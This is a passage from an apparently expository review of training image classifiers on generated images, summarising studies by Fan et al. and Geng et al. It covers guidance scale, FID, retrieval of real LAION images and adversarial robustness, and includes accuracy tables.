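The number of examples cancels out, so only a different source changes a network's line. Adding examples raises accuracy on both tests and moves the network along that line. Mixing two sources makes θ a weighted average of their average images, so the slope falls between the two original slopes.

This result changes when there is an attacker. Extra examples narrow the gap between clean and robust accuracy in Schmidt and colleagues' model, whereas no number of examples can correct a mismatch between the training source and the test data in Nguyen and colleagues' model.

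Effective robustness also differs from accuracy. A network trained on the 30-million mixture could be more accurate on sketches than one trained on 15 million pairs from the better source, simply because it is further along its line. Hu and colleagues raised certified accuracy by mixing original and generated images, but they measured that accuracy directly rather than effective robustness, and their test images came from the same source as the originals.

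Nguyen and colleagues also proved that filtering can improve the slope in this model if the filtering network is more robust than one trained on the unfiltered data. LAION used a CLIP model as a filter, discarding pairs whose image and caption matched poorly.

### Generated images and unfamiliar tests

In *Scaling Laws of Synthetic Images for Model Training ... for Now*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2023) trained ImageNet classifiers entirely on images from text-to-image models. They varied the prompts and the *guidance scale*, which sets how closely the generator follows a prompt. A higher guidance scale makes objects easier to recognise but the images less varied. The table shows the accuracy of classifiers trained on real photographs and of those trained on images from Stable Diffusion, an openly available text-to-image model.

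| Training images | Number | ImageNet-V2 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real ImageNet photographs | 1.3 million | 68.8% | 42.2% | 31.2% |
| Class names, guidance 7.5 | 64 million | 26.9% | 28.9% | 18.0% |
| Class names, guidance 2 | 1 million | 39.1% | 41.0% | 23.0% |
| Class names, guidance 2 | 64 million | 46.0% | 52.5% | 32.4% |
| Captions of ImageNet photographs, guidance 2 | 64 million | 55.0% | 53.2% | 32.2% |
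| 80 prompt templates, guidance 2 | 64 million | 49.6% | 69.3% | 44.7% |

With the same generator and prompts, one million images made with weak guidance beat 64 million made with strong guidance on all three tests, although training on the larger set also ran longer. Similarly, in adversarial training on CIFAR-10, adding more very poor images soon stopped helping.

Classifiers trained on generated images did much worse than those trained on real ones when tested on new photographs, but better on renderings and sketches. The prompts are probably part of the reason for the better results. The 80 templates, written by CLIP's developers, include phrases such as "a drawing of" and "a sculpture of", so some of the training images resemble the test images. Stable Diffusion was also trained on a web collection that contains a lot of artwork. On ImageNet-A, a set of real photographs that earlier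 classifiers got wrong, none of the generated sets matched the 18.7% accuracy from training on real photographs.

FID was again an unreliable guide to accuracy. A classifier trained on 1.3 million images from Google's Imagen model, which had an FID of 4.55, reached 61.5% accuracy on the ordinary ImageNet test. One trained on as many Stable Diffusion images, which had a better FID of 2.45, reached 55.0%. Fan and colleagues found that, across individual classes, additional images helped most where the generator's images were recognisable, while FID and variety within a class barely predicted the benefit. Generators often produced images of the wrong thing for classes such as "tiger cat" and "vine snake", so more images of those classes helped little.

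Generated images helped more when they supplemented real photographs than when they replaced them. Fan and colleagues trained CLIP models on web captions, pairing each caption with its real photograph, a generated image, or one of the two chosen at random. The table gives the models' average accuracy on 15 classification tasks.

| Captions | Generated only | Real only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 7.9% | 9.9% | 16.5% |
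| 8 million | 27.4% | 41.5% | 45.6% |
| 128 million | 42.9% | 62.3% | 63.4% |
| 371 million | 48.8% | 65.7% | 66.1% |

Using both kinds of image doubled the number of distinct images without adding captions or drawing more samples during training. The benefit was large for small datasets and almost disappeared for the largest. Gains in Wang and colleagues' adversarial training on CIFAR-10 were also large at first and then small.

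### Retrieving real images instead

If a generator learned from web photographs, one could also search those photographs for useful ones and train on them directly. In *The Unmet Promise of Synthetic Training Images*, Geng, Hsieh and colleagues (2024) compared the two options by further training a CLIP model for five classification tasks. They used either images from Stable Diffusion or real images from LAION-2B, the collection of two billion image-caption pairs that Stable Diffusion was trained on. They found the real images by searching captions for class names or by using CLIP to match images and captions to a description. From both sets, they kept the 30% of images in each class that best matched their label according to CLIP.

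Retrieved images worked as well as generated images, or better, on every task. The difference was largest for recognising aircraft models. On that task, the original CLIP network with a trained final layer reached 64.9% accuracy. Further training on 139,000 generated images raised this to 68.7%, while the same number of retrieved images raised it to 82.7%. Matching the accuracy from 15,000 retrieved images took about 500,000 generated ones. Adding generated images to the full retrieved set lowered accuracy.

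The starting CLIP model had already been trained on LAION-2B, which included the retrieved images, so the benefit must have come largely from concentrating on relevant images and giving them class labels.

To find out what was wrong with the generated images, Geng and colleagues added noise to retrieved photographs and had Stable Diffusion remove it. This introduced the generator's typical flaws but kept most of the content. On aircraft, any amount of this processing lowered accuracy, but moderately processed photographs still gave clearly higher accuracy than fully generated images. The generated aircraft often had the wrong number of engines or wheels. CLIP still scored the generated images higher on average than the retrieved ones, so filtering by CLIP score could not detect such errors.

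In adversarial training on CIFAR-10, selected real images also helped as much as a far larger number of generated ones. But if the generator is trained only on CIFAR-10, there is no larger collection to search, so retrieval would return only images that the classifier already trains on.

Geng and colleagues measured only accuracy and left robustness to later work. Their comparison would be most relevant to cases like Wang and colleagues' TinyImageNet experiment, in which a generator trained on all of ImageNet raised robust accuracy by almost ten points. ImageNet has only about 250,000 photographs of TinyImageNet's 200 classes, a quarter as many as the images Wang and colleagues generated. Adversarially training a classifier directly on those photographs would show how much of the gain came from the generator and how much from the extra photographs used to train it.
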